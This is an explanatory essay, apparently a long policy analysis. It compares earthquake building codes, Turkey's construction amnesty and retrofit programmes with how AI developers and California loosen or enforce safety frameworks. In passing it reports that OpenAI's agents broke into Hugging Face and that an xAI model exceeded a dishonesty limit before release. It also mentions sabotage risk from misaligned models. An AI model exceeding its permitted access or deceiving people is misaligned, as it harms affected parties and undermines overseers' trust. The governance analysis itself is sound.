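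*Public sector corruption and major earthquakes* (Escaleras, Anbarci and Register, 2007) uses a method better suited to separating the two. It analyses 344 earthquakes between 1975 and 2003, controlling for each one's magnitude, its distance from population centres, how often the country has earthquakes and how developed the country is. It also tries to account for other conditions in a country that may affect both corruption and the number of deaths. Countries with more public sector corruption still had more earthquake deaths.

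Cevik and Jalles (2023), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, found a similar link for natural disasters in general, and a stronger one in developing countries. The three studies make it likely that corruption increases deaths in earthquakes, but none of them counts bribes. A country that people rate as corrupt may also have too few inspectors, slow courts and poorly trained engineers, and researchers can't tell from a national index which of these problems made a building collapse.

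### Why bribery is a poor guide to AI so far

There is no comparable evidence for AI developers, and nobody could produce it yet. A study like these needs hundreds of disasters in dozens of countries, but only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the leading AI models. The disputes over xAI's dishonesty limit, GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think are about what the companies tested, published and promised, and none involves a claim that anyone paid an official. A bribe could still have gone unreported, since the people involved would try to hide it.

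AI developers currently have less to gain from bribery than builders do. A builder needs a permit, several inspections and a certificate, and an official can take a bribe for each. A developer in California needs none of these to release a model. The temptation would grow if officials could block access to a model, as the federal government has already done with export controls. California's proposed power to order an emergency shutdown would also leave a very valuable decision to a few people. If an official's signature can save a company $100 million, a government needs to protect that decision better than a city protects a column inspection, for example by requiring several people to sign and publishing their reasons.

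#### How legislators narrowed SB 53

AI companies lobby legislators to change laws. This differs from bribing a building inspector, which buys a secret exception for one building. A lobbyist argues openly for a rule that will apply to everyone, and legislators have to vote on it in public. But unlike a single bribe, successful lobbying can weaken a safety rule for a whole industry.

California first tried to regulate frontier AI with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that was much stricter than his later SB 53. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He asked a group of experts for a new approach, and they published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 at first mainly protected whistleblowers. Wiener added the duty to publish a safety framework that summer, and legislators then cut the bill back before passing it in September.

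| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Highest penalty | A percentage of the cost of training the model | $10 million | $1 million |

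The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill as amended on 5 September in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calling it "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Legislators had also shortened the list of incidents that developers must report.

The cuts were defensible, because Newsom had already vetoed a stricter bill and the alternative to a narrow law may have been no law. Nobody knew which tests or audits would work, and a law that prescribed the wrong ones could have made developers waste effort. Anthropic supported SB 53 that September, while arguing that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. But removing the audits made the law harder to enforce as well as cheaper to follow. A developer that keeps its promises loses little from an audit beyond time and some risk to its secrets, so removing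 audits mainly benefits developers that break their promises.

A list of amendments can't show which of these arguments persuaded legislators, or how much the industry's pressure mattered. The state weakened its law before anyone had to obey it, whereas Turkey gave amnesty to people who had already broken the law.

### Turkey's construction amnesty

In May 2018, the month before national elections, Turkey's parliament passed an amnesty that the government called *imar barışı*, or "zoning peace". The owner of almost any building finished before the end of 2017 could apply, whether it had an illegal balcony, several extra storeys or no permit at all. The main exceptions were buildings on other people's land and buildings in a few protected places, such as parts of Istanbul's historic centre and the shore of the Bosphorus.

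Owners applied online and described their buildings themselves. They paid 3 percent of the combined value of the land and the building for a home, and 5 percent for business premises. If an owner's share of the land was worth 50,000 lira and the flat 100,000, the fee was 4,500 lira, roughly $1,000 at the time.

In return, the owner received a registration certificate. The authorities cancelled any demolition order or unpaid fine for the violation, and the owner could legally connect the building to water, electricity and gas. The certificate stayed valid until someone rebuilt the property.

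No engineer had to visit the building, test its concrete or check whether the columns could carry an added floor. The law made the owner responsible for the building's resistance to earthquakes. But the owner of a single flat would need the neighbours' agreement to strengthen the columns, so the law mostly moved the blame to people who could do little about the danger.

Owners in ten of the provinces struck by the 2023 earthquakes held about 294,000 amnesty certificates, according to government figures. The head of the city planners' chamber in Istanbul put the number of buildings at up to 75,000. The certificate count may be higher because the owners of several flats in one block could each apply. At a campaign rally in Kahramanmaraş in 2019, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said the amnesty had solved the problems of 144,556 of the city's people.

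#### The government's case for the amnesty

In 2018, the ministry responsible for construction estimated that more than half of Turkey's buildings, or nearly 13 million, did not fully comply with building rules. No government could demolish them all, and their residents needed homes. Many had bought their homes and had done nothing wrong themselves. The law's stated purpose was to prepare for disasters by recording these buildings, and the government intended to spend the fees on replacing unsafe ones.

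Most of this argument is sound. Legalising an enclosed balcony is probably harmless, and an owner who no longer fears demolition is more likely to let an engineer in. The amnesty also didn't weaken any column, and most of these buildings would have been standing in February 2023 without it, because municipalities had failed to demolish them for years. A researcher therefore can't work out how many deaths the amnesty caused from the number of certificates alone, and would also have to know which registered buildings fell, whether the forgiven fault contributed, and whether anyone would otherwise have corrected it.

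But a register is a poor guide to the danger if it doesn't record how strong each building is. The government could have registered every building but certified tall ones only after an engineer had checked them. It could also have offered owners a cheaper certificate if they made repairs. Instead, it charged the same percentage for a harmless change as for one that could make the building collapse.

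#### How an amnesty encourages the next violation

An amnesty also affects people who haven't yet broken a rule. Suppose an owner can make $50,000 by illegally adding a storey. There is a 40 percent chance that the city will act, in which case a fine and demolition would cost the owner $150,000. The expected loss of $60,000 exceeds the gain, so a purely selfish owner obeys the rule.

Now suppose the owner thinks there is an even chance that parliament will pass an amnesty before the city acts, with a fee of $5,000. If the city would otherwise have acted, the owner now expects to lose the average of $150,000 and $5,000, or $77,500. With a 40 percent chance of action, the expected loss is $31,000, so adding the storey has become profitable, even though the inspectors are as competent and honest as before and the penalty on paper is the same.

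Turkish owners had good reason to expect another amnesty. Parliament had passed a series of them since the 1940s, each with a cutoff date that was supposed to make it the last, and another proposal was awaiting a vote when the 2023 earthquakes struck. Amnesties also penalise honest builders, because a builder who obeyed the height limit sold fewer flats than a rival who ignored it and later paid a small fee. Postponing a retrofit deadline can have a similar effect, since owners who have already paid for the work see others avoid it.

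A government could grant AI developers something similar, for example by passing a federal law that replaced California's and cancelled any pending cases under it. Developers can also loosen their own frameworks without a government's help.

### Anthropic's change to its promise to pause

The most debated change to an AI safety framework is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares its text with that of version 2.2, from May 2025.

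| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | To carry out Anthropic's own plans and report on the risks; stricter safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Use temporary measures, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training, depending on what is missing | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors can show strong safety |
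| Threshold for automated AI research | Replacing an entry-level researcher at Anthropic; a higher threshold for dramatically faster progress | Compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at the higher research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |

The older promise was less absolute than many people thought. Anthropic expected that temporary measures would usually be enough and that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". Its specific instruction to pause training applied only to the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic has since met. More dangerous models were covered only by the general promise not to train or deploy them without adequate safeguards.

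A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. According to GovAI, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

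GovAI also described how Anthropic's default has changed. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if its competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will adopt the strict ones only if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could lead to the same result, but they differ when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic no longer has to find a reason to relax. Instead, someone has to show that the conditions for strict safeguards are met, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

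#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave a collective action problem as the main reason for the change. The world's risk depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace. The developer that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

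The company also argued that it had specified some of its early rules badly. Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left the safeguards for later levels mostly undefined in 2023, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. The thresholds were also much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

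Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. But ambiguous results weakened the case for joint action, and American politics had moved away from regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, whose highest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. RAND concluded that this level was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

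The company considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It credited the policy with pushing it to build the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Karnofsky also described pressure to conclude that a model was below a threshold.

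#### Does a lone pause reduce risk?

The argument about competitors depends on how they would respond to a pause. Suppose Company A's models create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and the models of Company B, a less careful competitor, create a 2 percent chance. If A pauses and B carries on as before, the total falls from about 3 percent to 2 percent. But A's customers, investors and researchers might move to B. If that speeds B up so much that its risk rises to 3.5 percent, A's pause has increased the total risk.

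A pause by one company therefore helps unless it adds more risk from other companies than it removes. Nobody has measured this, and Anthropic offered an argument instead of an estimate. The argument is plausible if a pause lasts long enough for another company to take the lead, but much less so for a delay of a few weeks. A pause could also reduce the risk from other companies. GovAI noted that stopping would have sent a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could have prompted others to tackle the collective problem.

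RAND doubts that a single company can reach its fifth and highest security level, but the safeguard that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations roughly matches the fourth. RAND's doubts therefore don't show that one company can't reach the fourth level, although doing so could still be very expensive.

GovAI's writers disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred the open change to a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow, and noted that the change hadn't lowered any existing safeguard. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also thought a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.

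*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The concession matters because people had given Anthropic credit for the stronger promise for more than two years.

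### Clauses that depend on competitors

Other developers have similar ways out. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully add to the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind recommends industry-wide security levels, but warns that they are much less useful if only one company applies them. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could stay below that level if a competitor's model already had the same ability.

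A builder couldn't use this argument, because weak columns in the block next door don't make weak columns in this one any less dangerous to its residents. Some AI risks are different because the public shares them. A criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from one unprotected model gains little from a second, so strict safeguards on the second model inconvenience honest users for a small benefit.

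The argument fails for harms that come from a developer's own conduct. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage would have been the same however careless other companies were. A sensible competitor clause would therefore cover only safeguards against misuse that criminals could easily commit with another model. It would not cover isolating test systems or monitoring a company's own agents.

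These clauses can also set off a chain reaction. Suppose five developers all promise strict safeguards unless a competitor abandons them. If one does, the other four may all relax theirs, even though each would have preferred to stay strict. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless developer limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but they can still end up only slightly better than the worst company's. Anthropic added a clause that works in the opposite direction. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily to delay a release.

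### Separate documents for legal compliance

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that it was the first major technology company to do so. Wu quoted Anthropic's argument that under the law, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic also praised the law for giving developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

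Two months later, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained the change publicly and at length, so it didn't contradict what it had said about SB 53. But the change shows how little the law protects a promise made in a voluntary document. Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the separate trust. Only the policy itself requires Anthropic to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, whereas state law requires it to publish and justify changes to its SB 53 framework.

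Companies have practical reasons to keep two documents. Laws define catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths or amounts of damage, while Anthropic uses a broader definition that includes threats to humanity's existence. OpenAI similarly says it keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the Frontier Governance Framework because the former may use different definitions and doesn't depend on the amount of computing power specified in a law.

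A second, voluntary document may also encourage a company to set harder goals. If the state could fine the company for missing any goal it published, its lawyers would advise it to publish only easy ones. But readers can't easily tell which promises a court would enforce, and the company can move a burdensome promise to the voluntary document. The dispute over the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards arose partly because OpenAI treated ratings under one document as satisfying the other.

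OpenAI's procedure for changing its legal document gives outsiders little control. The company's legal department oversees updates and decides which ones are necessary. It presents important changes to a board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons, as SB 53 requires, so the public can find out that a rule has been loosened but has no say in the decision.

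### Telling a correction from an amnesty

Frameworks have to change, because developers wrote them before they knew what their models would be able to do. A good correction and a self-granted amnesty can look the same on paper, since both may replace a strict rule with a looser one. Three questions help to separate them:

- Did the developer change the rule before or after it began to restrict something the developer wanted to do?
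- What evidence did the developer give that the old rule was wrong, as opposed to expensive?
- Who approved the change, and did they stand to gain from it?

| Change | Timing | Evidence offered | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's 2018 amnesty | After owners had broken the rules | None on the strength of each building | Parliament |
| Narrowing of SB 53 | Before the law took effect | Arguments about cost and flexibility | Legislature and governor |
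| Anthropic, 2024: tests every six months instead of three | After a missed deadline | Its own experience of rushed tests | Its board |
| Anthropic, 2025: fewer insiders covered by ASL-3 security | Eight days before it released the first ASL-3 model | Reasoning about likely attackers | Its board |
| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause | Before it had to pause | Ambiguous tests; an argument about competitors | Its board |
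| Anthropic, February 2026: entry-level researcher threshold | When it could barely rule out a breach | Ambiguous tests | Its board |
| xAI, 2026: limit on dishonesty | After a model had exceeded it | A modified test, which doesn't explain having no limit | xAI |

The change in 2024 was probably a correction despite its timing. Anthropic's page of updates to the policy (2026) lists several ways the company fell short of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic said the short interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. A three-day delay is trivial, the company reported it voluntarily, and its reason for the change is believable. But six months is a long time between tests when models improve quickly, and better staffing could have solved the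 same problem.

The change in May 2025 is more troubling. Until then, the only possible thieves that Anthropic did not require ASL-3 security to stop were highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that someone who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to defeat its filters than to obtain stolen weights. This reasoning may be right, but it would have been easier to believe if Anthropic had reached it months earlier. An outside reviewer could also have tested it.

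Version 3.0 contains both kinds of change. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause before it had to pause, and gave its reasons in detail, so calling this an amnesty seems too harsh. Removing the entry-level researcher threshold is harder to defend. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before removing the threshold, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

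In the company's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as that warning, covering much of the same ground. Its new Risk Reports continue some of this work. But describing a risk in a report is easier than having to show that the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic revised the replacement threshold in April and again in July. The July text (version 3.4) covers a case where AI tools greatly speed up research while other causes slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without the tools, but stays at its usual speed with them. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, but under the July text the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration, and that steady progress isn't one. This is a reasonable clarification, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

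Some revisions have not favoured the company. In April, Anthropic gave its separate trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also stated more clearly that it may pause even when none of its written conditions applies, though this does not commit it to pausing.

xAI's case is the closest to an amnesty. Its model exceeded the limit on dishonesty within a week, the company released it anyway, and the limit later disappeared. If the test had become unreliable, xAI could have replaced the limit with one based on a better test.

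A body with the authority to loosen a rule may also have an interest in loosening it. Turkey's parliament had the authority to pass its amnesty, but it did so just before an election in which millions of owners could vote. An AI company's directors have a duty to the company, which may lose a great deal from a delay. A better approver would be someone who gains nothing from the looser rule, such as a regulator or an evaluator the company can't dismiss.

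Building departments have a simple way to keep rule changes from benefiting the projects that prompted them. Builders normally have to follow the code in force when they applied for the permit, even if a new one takes effect during construction. AI developers could copy this by applying a looser rule only to models whose training begins after they publish it. Anthropic would have had to judge Opus 4.6, and any other model it was already training in February 2026, by the old threshold for automated research.

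## Retrofit costs and systems already in use

When builders must follow the code in force on the date of their permit, they can't profit from a looser code introduced halfway through a project, but a stricter code also leaves finished buildings unchanged. Turkey's much better 1998 code didn't strengthen any existing buildings, and nearly all the buildings that collapsed in 2023 were from before 2000.

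Legislators have good reasons to exempt existing buildings from new requirements. Adding extra steel ties to a column costs little before the concrete is poured, but retrofitting a finished building means breaking into walls, wrapping or replacing columns, and sometimes moving residents out. The owners also followed the rules of their day, and no city could take action against most of its buildings at once.

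Many codes affect an old building only when its owner makes changes. Filippova, Hopkins and Ingham (2025), in *Analysis of seismic risk mitigation programmes in overseas jurisdictions*, a study for New Zealand's government, give Seattle and Portland as examples. In both cities, a new use or more occupants can require the owner to have the building evaluated and perhaps strengthened. Both cities also considered requiring owners to strengthen all unreinforced brick buildings, but the plans stalled over cost and owners' opposition.

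### Why owners rarely strengthen buildings unprompted

Suppose an owner could strengthen a block of ten flats for $100,000. Each year there is a 0.2 percent chance of an earthquake strong enough to wreck the unstrengthened block, in which case the retrofit would save the owner $1 million. On average, the retrofit saves $2,000 a year.

Money saved decades from now is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a saving of $2,000 a year for 50 years is worth

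$2,000 × (1 − 1.04^−50) / 0.04 ≈ $43,000

The owner would spend $100,000 to gain $43,000. An owner who plans to sell in ten years would gain only about $16,000, unless the buyer paid extra for the stronger building.

The retrofit would also protect residents. If it prevented half a death per earthquake on average, and we value a life at $10 million, each earthquake would do $6 million less harm, including the owner's $1 million. Over 50 years, that reduction is worth about $258,000. The retrofit is a good investment for society, but not for the owner, who pays the whole bill and gets a sixth of the benefit.

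The result for society depends heavily on how many deaths the retrofit prevents. A figure of half a death per building may be too high for California's most common retrofits, which strengthen soft-storey apartment blocks, buildings with a weak, open ground floor usually used for parking or shops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite California's year of quakes, some cities not acting on collapse-prone apartments* (2024), the 1994 Northridge earthquake destroyed or seriously damaged about 200 of these buildings, and 16 people died in one of them. If nobody died in the others, the average was 0.08 deaths per building.

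| Who and what the sum counts | Harm avoided per earthquake | Value over 50 years | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's property only | $1 million | $43,000 | −$57,000 |
| Property and 0.5 deaths | $6 million | $258,000 | +$158,000 |
| Property and 0.08 deaths | $1.8 million | $77,000 | −$23,000 |

The retrofit breaks even if it prevents about one death in every eight earthquakes. The table leaves out injuries, damage to neighbouring buildings and the cost of rehousing families, all of which strengthen the case for retrofitting. Seismologist Lucy Jones pointed out that collapses leave people homeless in a city that already has a severe homelessness problem. Even so, the case is much stronger for a crowded building in a dangerous place than for a half-empty one where strong earthquakes are rare.

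An owner could recover some of the cost if tenants paid more to live in a safer building. But Filippova and colleagues report that strengthened concrete buildings in Los Angeles don't earn much higher rents, which makes banks reluctant to lend for the work. Tenants may not know which buildings are safe. Some evidently do care once they can look a building up. In 2023 the Los Angeles Times published a map based on the city's retrofit records. The newspaper's *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024) recounts that several owners complained they had lost tenants because the map wrongly showed their buildings as unretrofitted.

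The threat of a lawsuit also gives owners a reason to act. California juries have sided with victims' families against owners who knew of the danger and did nothing. If the owner in the example expected to pay a fifth of the value of the lives lost, the retrofit's value to the owner would double to about $86,000, which is still less than the retrofit costs.

### Los Angeles's 2015 ordinance

In 2015, Los Angeles ordered owners to strengthen soft-storey blocks of four or more flats built before 1978. Under the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *Soft Story Retrofit Program*, each owner has two years from receiving an order to submit plans, three and a half years to get a permit and seven years to finish. The department sent its first orders to owners of the largest buildings in May 2016 and its last orders in November 2017.

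Only 14 percent of the buildings complied in March 2019, according to KFI AM 640's *14% of Soft-Story Structures Compliant With 2015 L.A. Seismic Retrofit Law* (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. hits $1-billion earthquake milestone* (2022) reported 65 percent by October 2022. The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024) reported 76 percent, or 9,377 of 12,347 buildings, in February 2024. Many of the remaining owners weren't late yet, because the department didn't order the smallest blocks to comply until September 2017, so their deadline was late 2024.

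The city's figures are unreliable, though. In July 2024, officials admitted to the Los Angeles Times that they had misreported for years which buildings were finished, mainly because the city had badly merged its permit and address databases. Most of the newspaper's examples were strengthened buildings that the city had listed as weak, so the true share may have been higher than 76 percent. The city had stopped publishing its monthly progress reports that February, and it promised to hire an auditor.

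Building permits give better evidence that the ordinance worked. Ababio, Burton and Derakhshan (2026) analysed more than 29,000 of them from three decades and found that soft-storey retrofits rose sharply after 2015. Los Angeles doesn't require retrofits of cripple walls, the short timber walls between a house's foundation and its ground floor, and those grew only gradually. The researchers also simulated a magnitude 7.1 earthquake on the Puente Hills fault and estimated that the soft-storey retrofits completed so far would reduce direct losses from such buildings by 41 percent. But owners had carried out fewer of these retrofits in socially vulnerable neighbourhoods.

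#### How owners and tenants share the bill

City officials estimate that a typical soft-storey retrofit costs between $80,000 and $160,000. Los Angeles lets owners pass half the cost on to tenants over ten years, up to $38 a month, according to a draft review of Californian programmes, *City of Palo Alto Seismic Hazard Identification and Risk Management Program* (Saiyed, 2025). San Francisco's earlier programme let owners pass on the whole cost, according to the New York Review of Architecture's *Soft Story*.

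In the ten-flat example, half the cost comes to about $42 a month per flat, so the limit applies and the tenants pay $45,600 in total. The owner pays the other $54,400 and gains $43,000, and so comes much closer to breaking even. If the retrofit prevents half a death per earthquake, the tenants' added safety is worth about $215,000, far more than they pay, but at the Northridge rate it is worth only about $34,000, which is less than they pay.

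State money can similarly reduce the owner's bill. The California Residential Mitigation Program's *EMR Retrofit Grant Registration* offers up to $49,600 for a soft-storey building with five to ten flats, which would cover nearly half the cost in the example.

#### Concrete buildings in the same city

Los Angeles also ordered retrofits of non-ductile concrete buildings from before 1977, giving owners 25 years to finish the work. In February 2024, retrofits were complete at only 6 percent of the 1,194 buildings, according to the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *Non-Ductile Concrete Retrofit Program Status* (2024). That figure is uncertain too, because the city's count of finished buildings rose to 91 in April and 127 in mid-July, then fell to 101 (about 8 percent) later that month, according to the Los Angeles Times.

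The long deadline explains much of this, but not all. Owners also had three years to submit a simple checklist about their building, and only 62 percent had done so by February 2024. Filippova and colleagues note that the programme has no explicit penalty for missing a deadline, so some owners may be waiting to see what happens. The retrofits are also far more expensive, typically $2 million to $7 million for a seven-storey building, and Saiyed mentions some that cost $15 million.

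### California's hospitals

After the Northridge earthquake, California gave existing hospitals until 2008 to make their buildings able to stay standing in an earthquake and until 2030 to make them able to keep operating after one. Legislators later moved the first deadline to 2020.

In late 2024, about 20 California hospitals still had at least one building that didn't meet the standard for remaining standing in an earthquake, according to KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*. The California Hospital Association's *2030 Seismic Requirements*, an industry page, predicted that every hospital would meet that standard by mid-2026, 18 years after the original deadline. The 2030 standard is much harder to meet, and in late 2024, 674 buildings at 251 of the state's 410 hospitals fell short of it.

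Hospitals blame the cost. A 2019 RAND study estimated that meeting the 2030 standard would cost between $34 billion and $143 billion, or more than $92 million per building on average. The hospital association paid for the study, so some caution is reasonable, and the range is very wide, but even $34 billion is a large sum. Some hospitals can clearly afford it and others can't. In early 2024, the most profitable quarter of hospitals had a margin of 13 percent, while the least profitable quarter lost money. Cathy Kennedy, a president of the state's nurses' union, objected that hospitals have "had 30 years to do this."

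In California, a hospital building that misses the deadline must stop treating patients. This penalty is so severe that hospitals have reason to doubt the state would impose it, since the more essential a building is, the harder it is for a government to close. An earthquake may not come for decades, but closing a town's only emergency department would harm people the same week.

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let every hospital apply for up to five more years to meet seismic standards. He signed a narrower one that lets small, rural and struggling hospitals apply for up to three, if they submit a plan with milestones. In August 2026, *Seismic compliance deadlines for GAC hospitals*, a timeline from the department that oversees hospital construction (HCAI), still gave 1 January 2030 as the deadline, or 2033 for hospitals with an approved delay. It also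 lists steps for each year until then, such as submitting drawings and getting permits, so officials can see well before 2030 which hospitals are falling behind.

In *Building on Shaky Ground*, the political philosopher Gah-Kai Leung (2024) argues that merely surviving an earthquake is too low a standard, and that building codes in general should aim for buildings people can still use afterwards, which is close to the 2030 standard. That may be right for new buildings, where it adds little to the cost, but California's hospitals show how much more it can cost in existing ones.

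### New Zealand's revised rules

New Zealand requires owners nationwide to strengthen or demolish "earthquake-prone" buildings, roughly those with less than a third of the strength required of a new one. Filippova and colleagues found this unusual, because most of the places they studied rely mainly on subsidies for private buildings. New Zealand offers owners no public money, and victims can't sue a negligent owner as they could in California, so the legal requirement is the only thing pushing owners to act.

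In November 2024, the minister responsible for New Zealand's rules on earthquake-prone buildings called the result "the worst of both worlds", according to Scoop, because owners were neither strengthening their buildings nor replacing them. Parliament extended the remediation deadlines by four years. RNZ's *Government gives extension to remediate quake prone buildings* (2024) reported that the government also ordered an independent review after owners complained that they couldn't afford the work in time.

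In September 2026, New Zealand's parliament unanimously passed a narrower system. It is expected to remove about half of the buildings from the earthquake-prone list and save owners and the economy NZ$8.2 billion (US$4.7 billion), according to Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026). The new system excludes Auckland and other areas with a low earthquake risk, but still covers the most dangerous brick and multi-storey concrete buildings in medium- and high-risk areas. The bill also proposed letting owners strengthen a building without also having to improve its fire safety and disabled access, according to the Ministry of Business, Innovation & Employment's *Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill first reading*.

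The retrofit calculation supports much of this. If strong shaking were a tenth as likely as in the example, 0.02 percent a year, the $100,000 retrofit would be worth only about $26,000, even counting half a death per earthquake. New Zealand also sorted its buildings by location and type before releasing any, which Turkey's construction amnesty did not do. While loosening some rules, it moved parts of coastal Otago to a higher risk zone, according to the government announcement carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026).

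The NZ$8.2 billion is what owners save, and the announcement gives no estimate of how many more people might die. Like an amnesty, the change also rewards delay, because Auckland owners who waited are now excused from work that others have already paid to do.

### Why some programmes finish and others don't

| Programme | Required? | Deadline | Who pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, soft-storey | Yes | 7 years from notice | Owners, who could pass on the cost | 94% of 4,941 buildings |
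| Los Angeles, soft-storey | Yes | 7 years from the order | Owners; up to half from tenants | About 76% in February 2024 |
| Los Angeles, concrete | Yes, with no explicit penalty | 25 years | Owners | About 6% in February 2024 |
| Burbank, soft-storey | No, until late 2024 at the earliest | None | Owners | 35 buildings from 2008 to 2024, with about 675 in the city |
| California hospitals, able to keep working | Yes | 2030, or 2033 for some | Hospitals, with small grants | 674 buildings short in late 2024 |
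| New Zealand | Yes | Extended by 4 years in 2024 | Owners | No completion rate in the government's announcement |

A legal requirement makes the biggest difference. In 1986, California told 365 local governments in its most dangerous earthquake zone to list their unreinforced brick buildings, but let each choose what to do about them. By 2006, owners had strengthened or demolished 87 percent of the buildings in places that required it, according to Filippova and colleagues. Where the work was voluntary, they had done so for 20 percent if the government offered financial help and 14 percent if it didn't. Places that chose a requirement may also have had richer owners or more worried voters, so the requirement may not explain all of this very large gap.

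Subsidies alone have led to few retrofits. Berkeley offered to pay up to 40 percent of the cost of strengthening concrete buildings. According to Saiyed, the owners of 41 of the 750 eligible buildings applied, and 11 retrofits went ahead. Oakland offered 75 percent for soft-storey buildings, which would leave the owner in the example paying $25,000 for a benefit of $43,000. Only about 200 of 1,400 owners applied, though that was more than the grant could cover. Paperwork may have put some off, and others may not have believed an earthquake would come. Subsidised projects in Oakland also cost more than twice as much as unsubsidised ones, so governments that subsidise retrofits need to check the bills.

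Alameda is a partial exception. Since 2009 it has required owners of soft-storey buildings to get an engineer's report and tell their tenants about the danger, but not to retrofit. It also promised owners who retrofitted voluntarily that no new rule would make them do so again for 15 years. About 70 percent of its roughly 209 soft-storey buildings no longer need strengthening. That is close to the result in Los Angeles, but Alameda is a small city and took much longer to get there.

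A requirement also needs someone to enforce it. Santa Monica passed a retrofit law in the 1990s and didn't enforce it, then passed another in 2017. By late 2024, owners had strengthened 64 percent of the soft-storey buildings, according to the Los Angeles Times. Cities with high completion rates send citations, put "unsafe" signs on buildings or restrict who can live in them.

The cost of a retrofit also matters. Soft-storey programmes require work on one floor, at a cost many owners can cover with a loan. Where the work costs millions, as in hospitals and concrete towers, governments have set very long deadlines or postponed them. Funding also affects whether a city is willing to enforce a requirement. San José passed a retrofit law in 2024 but postponed it by a year, largely because California had lost a $33 million federal grant that would have helped owners pay.

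### AI models that customers already use

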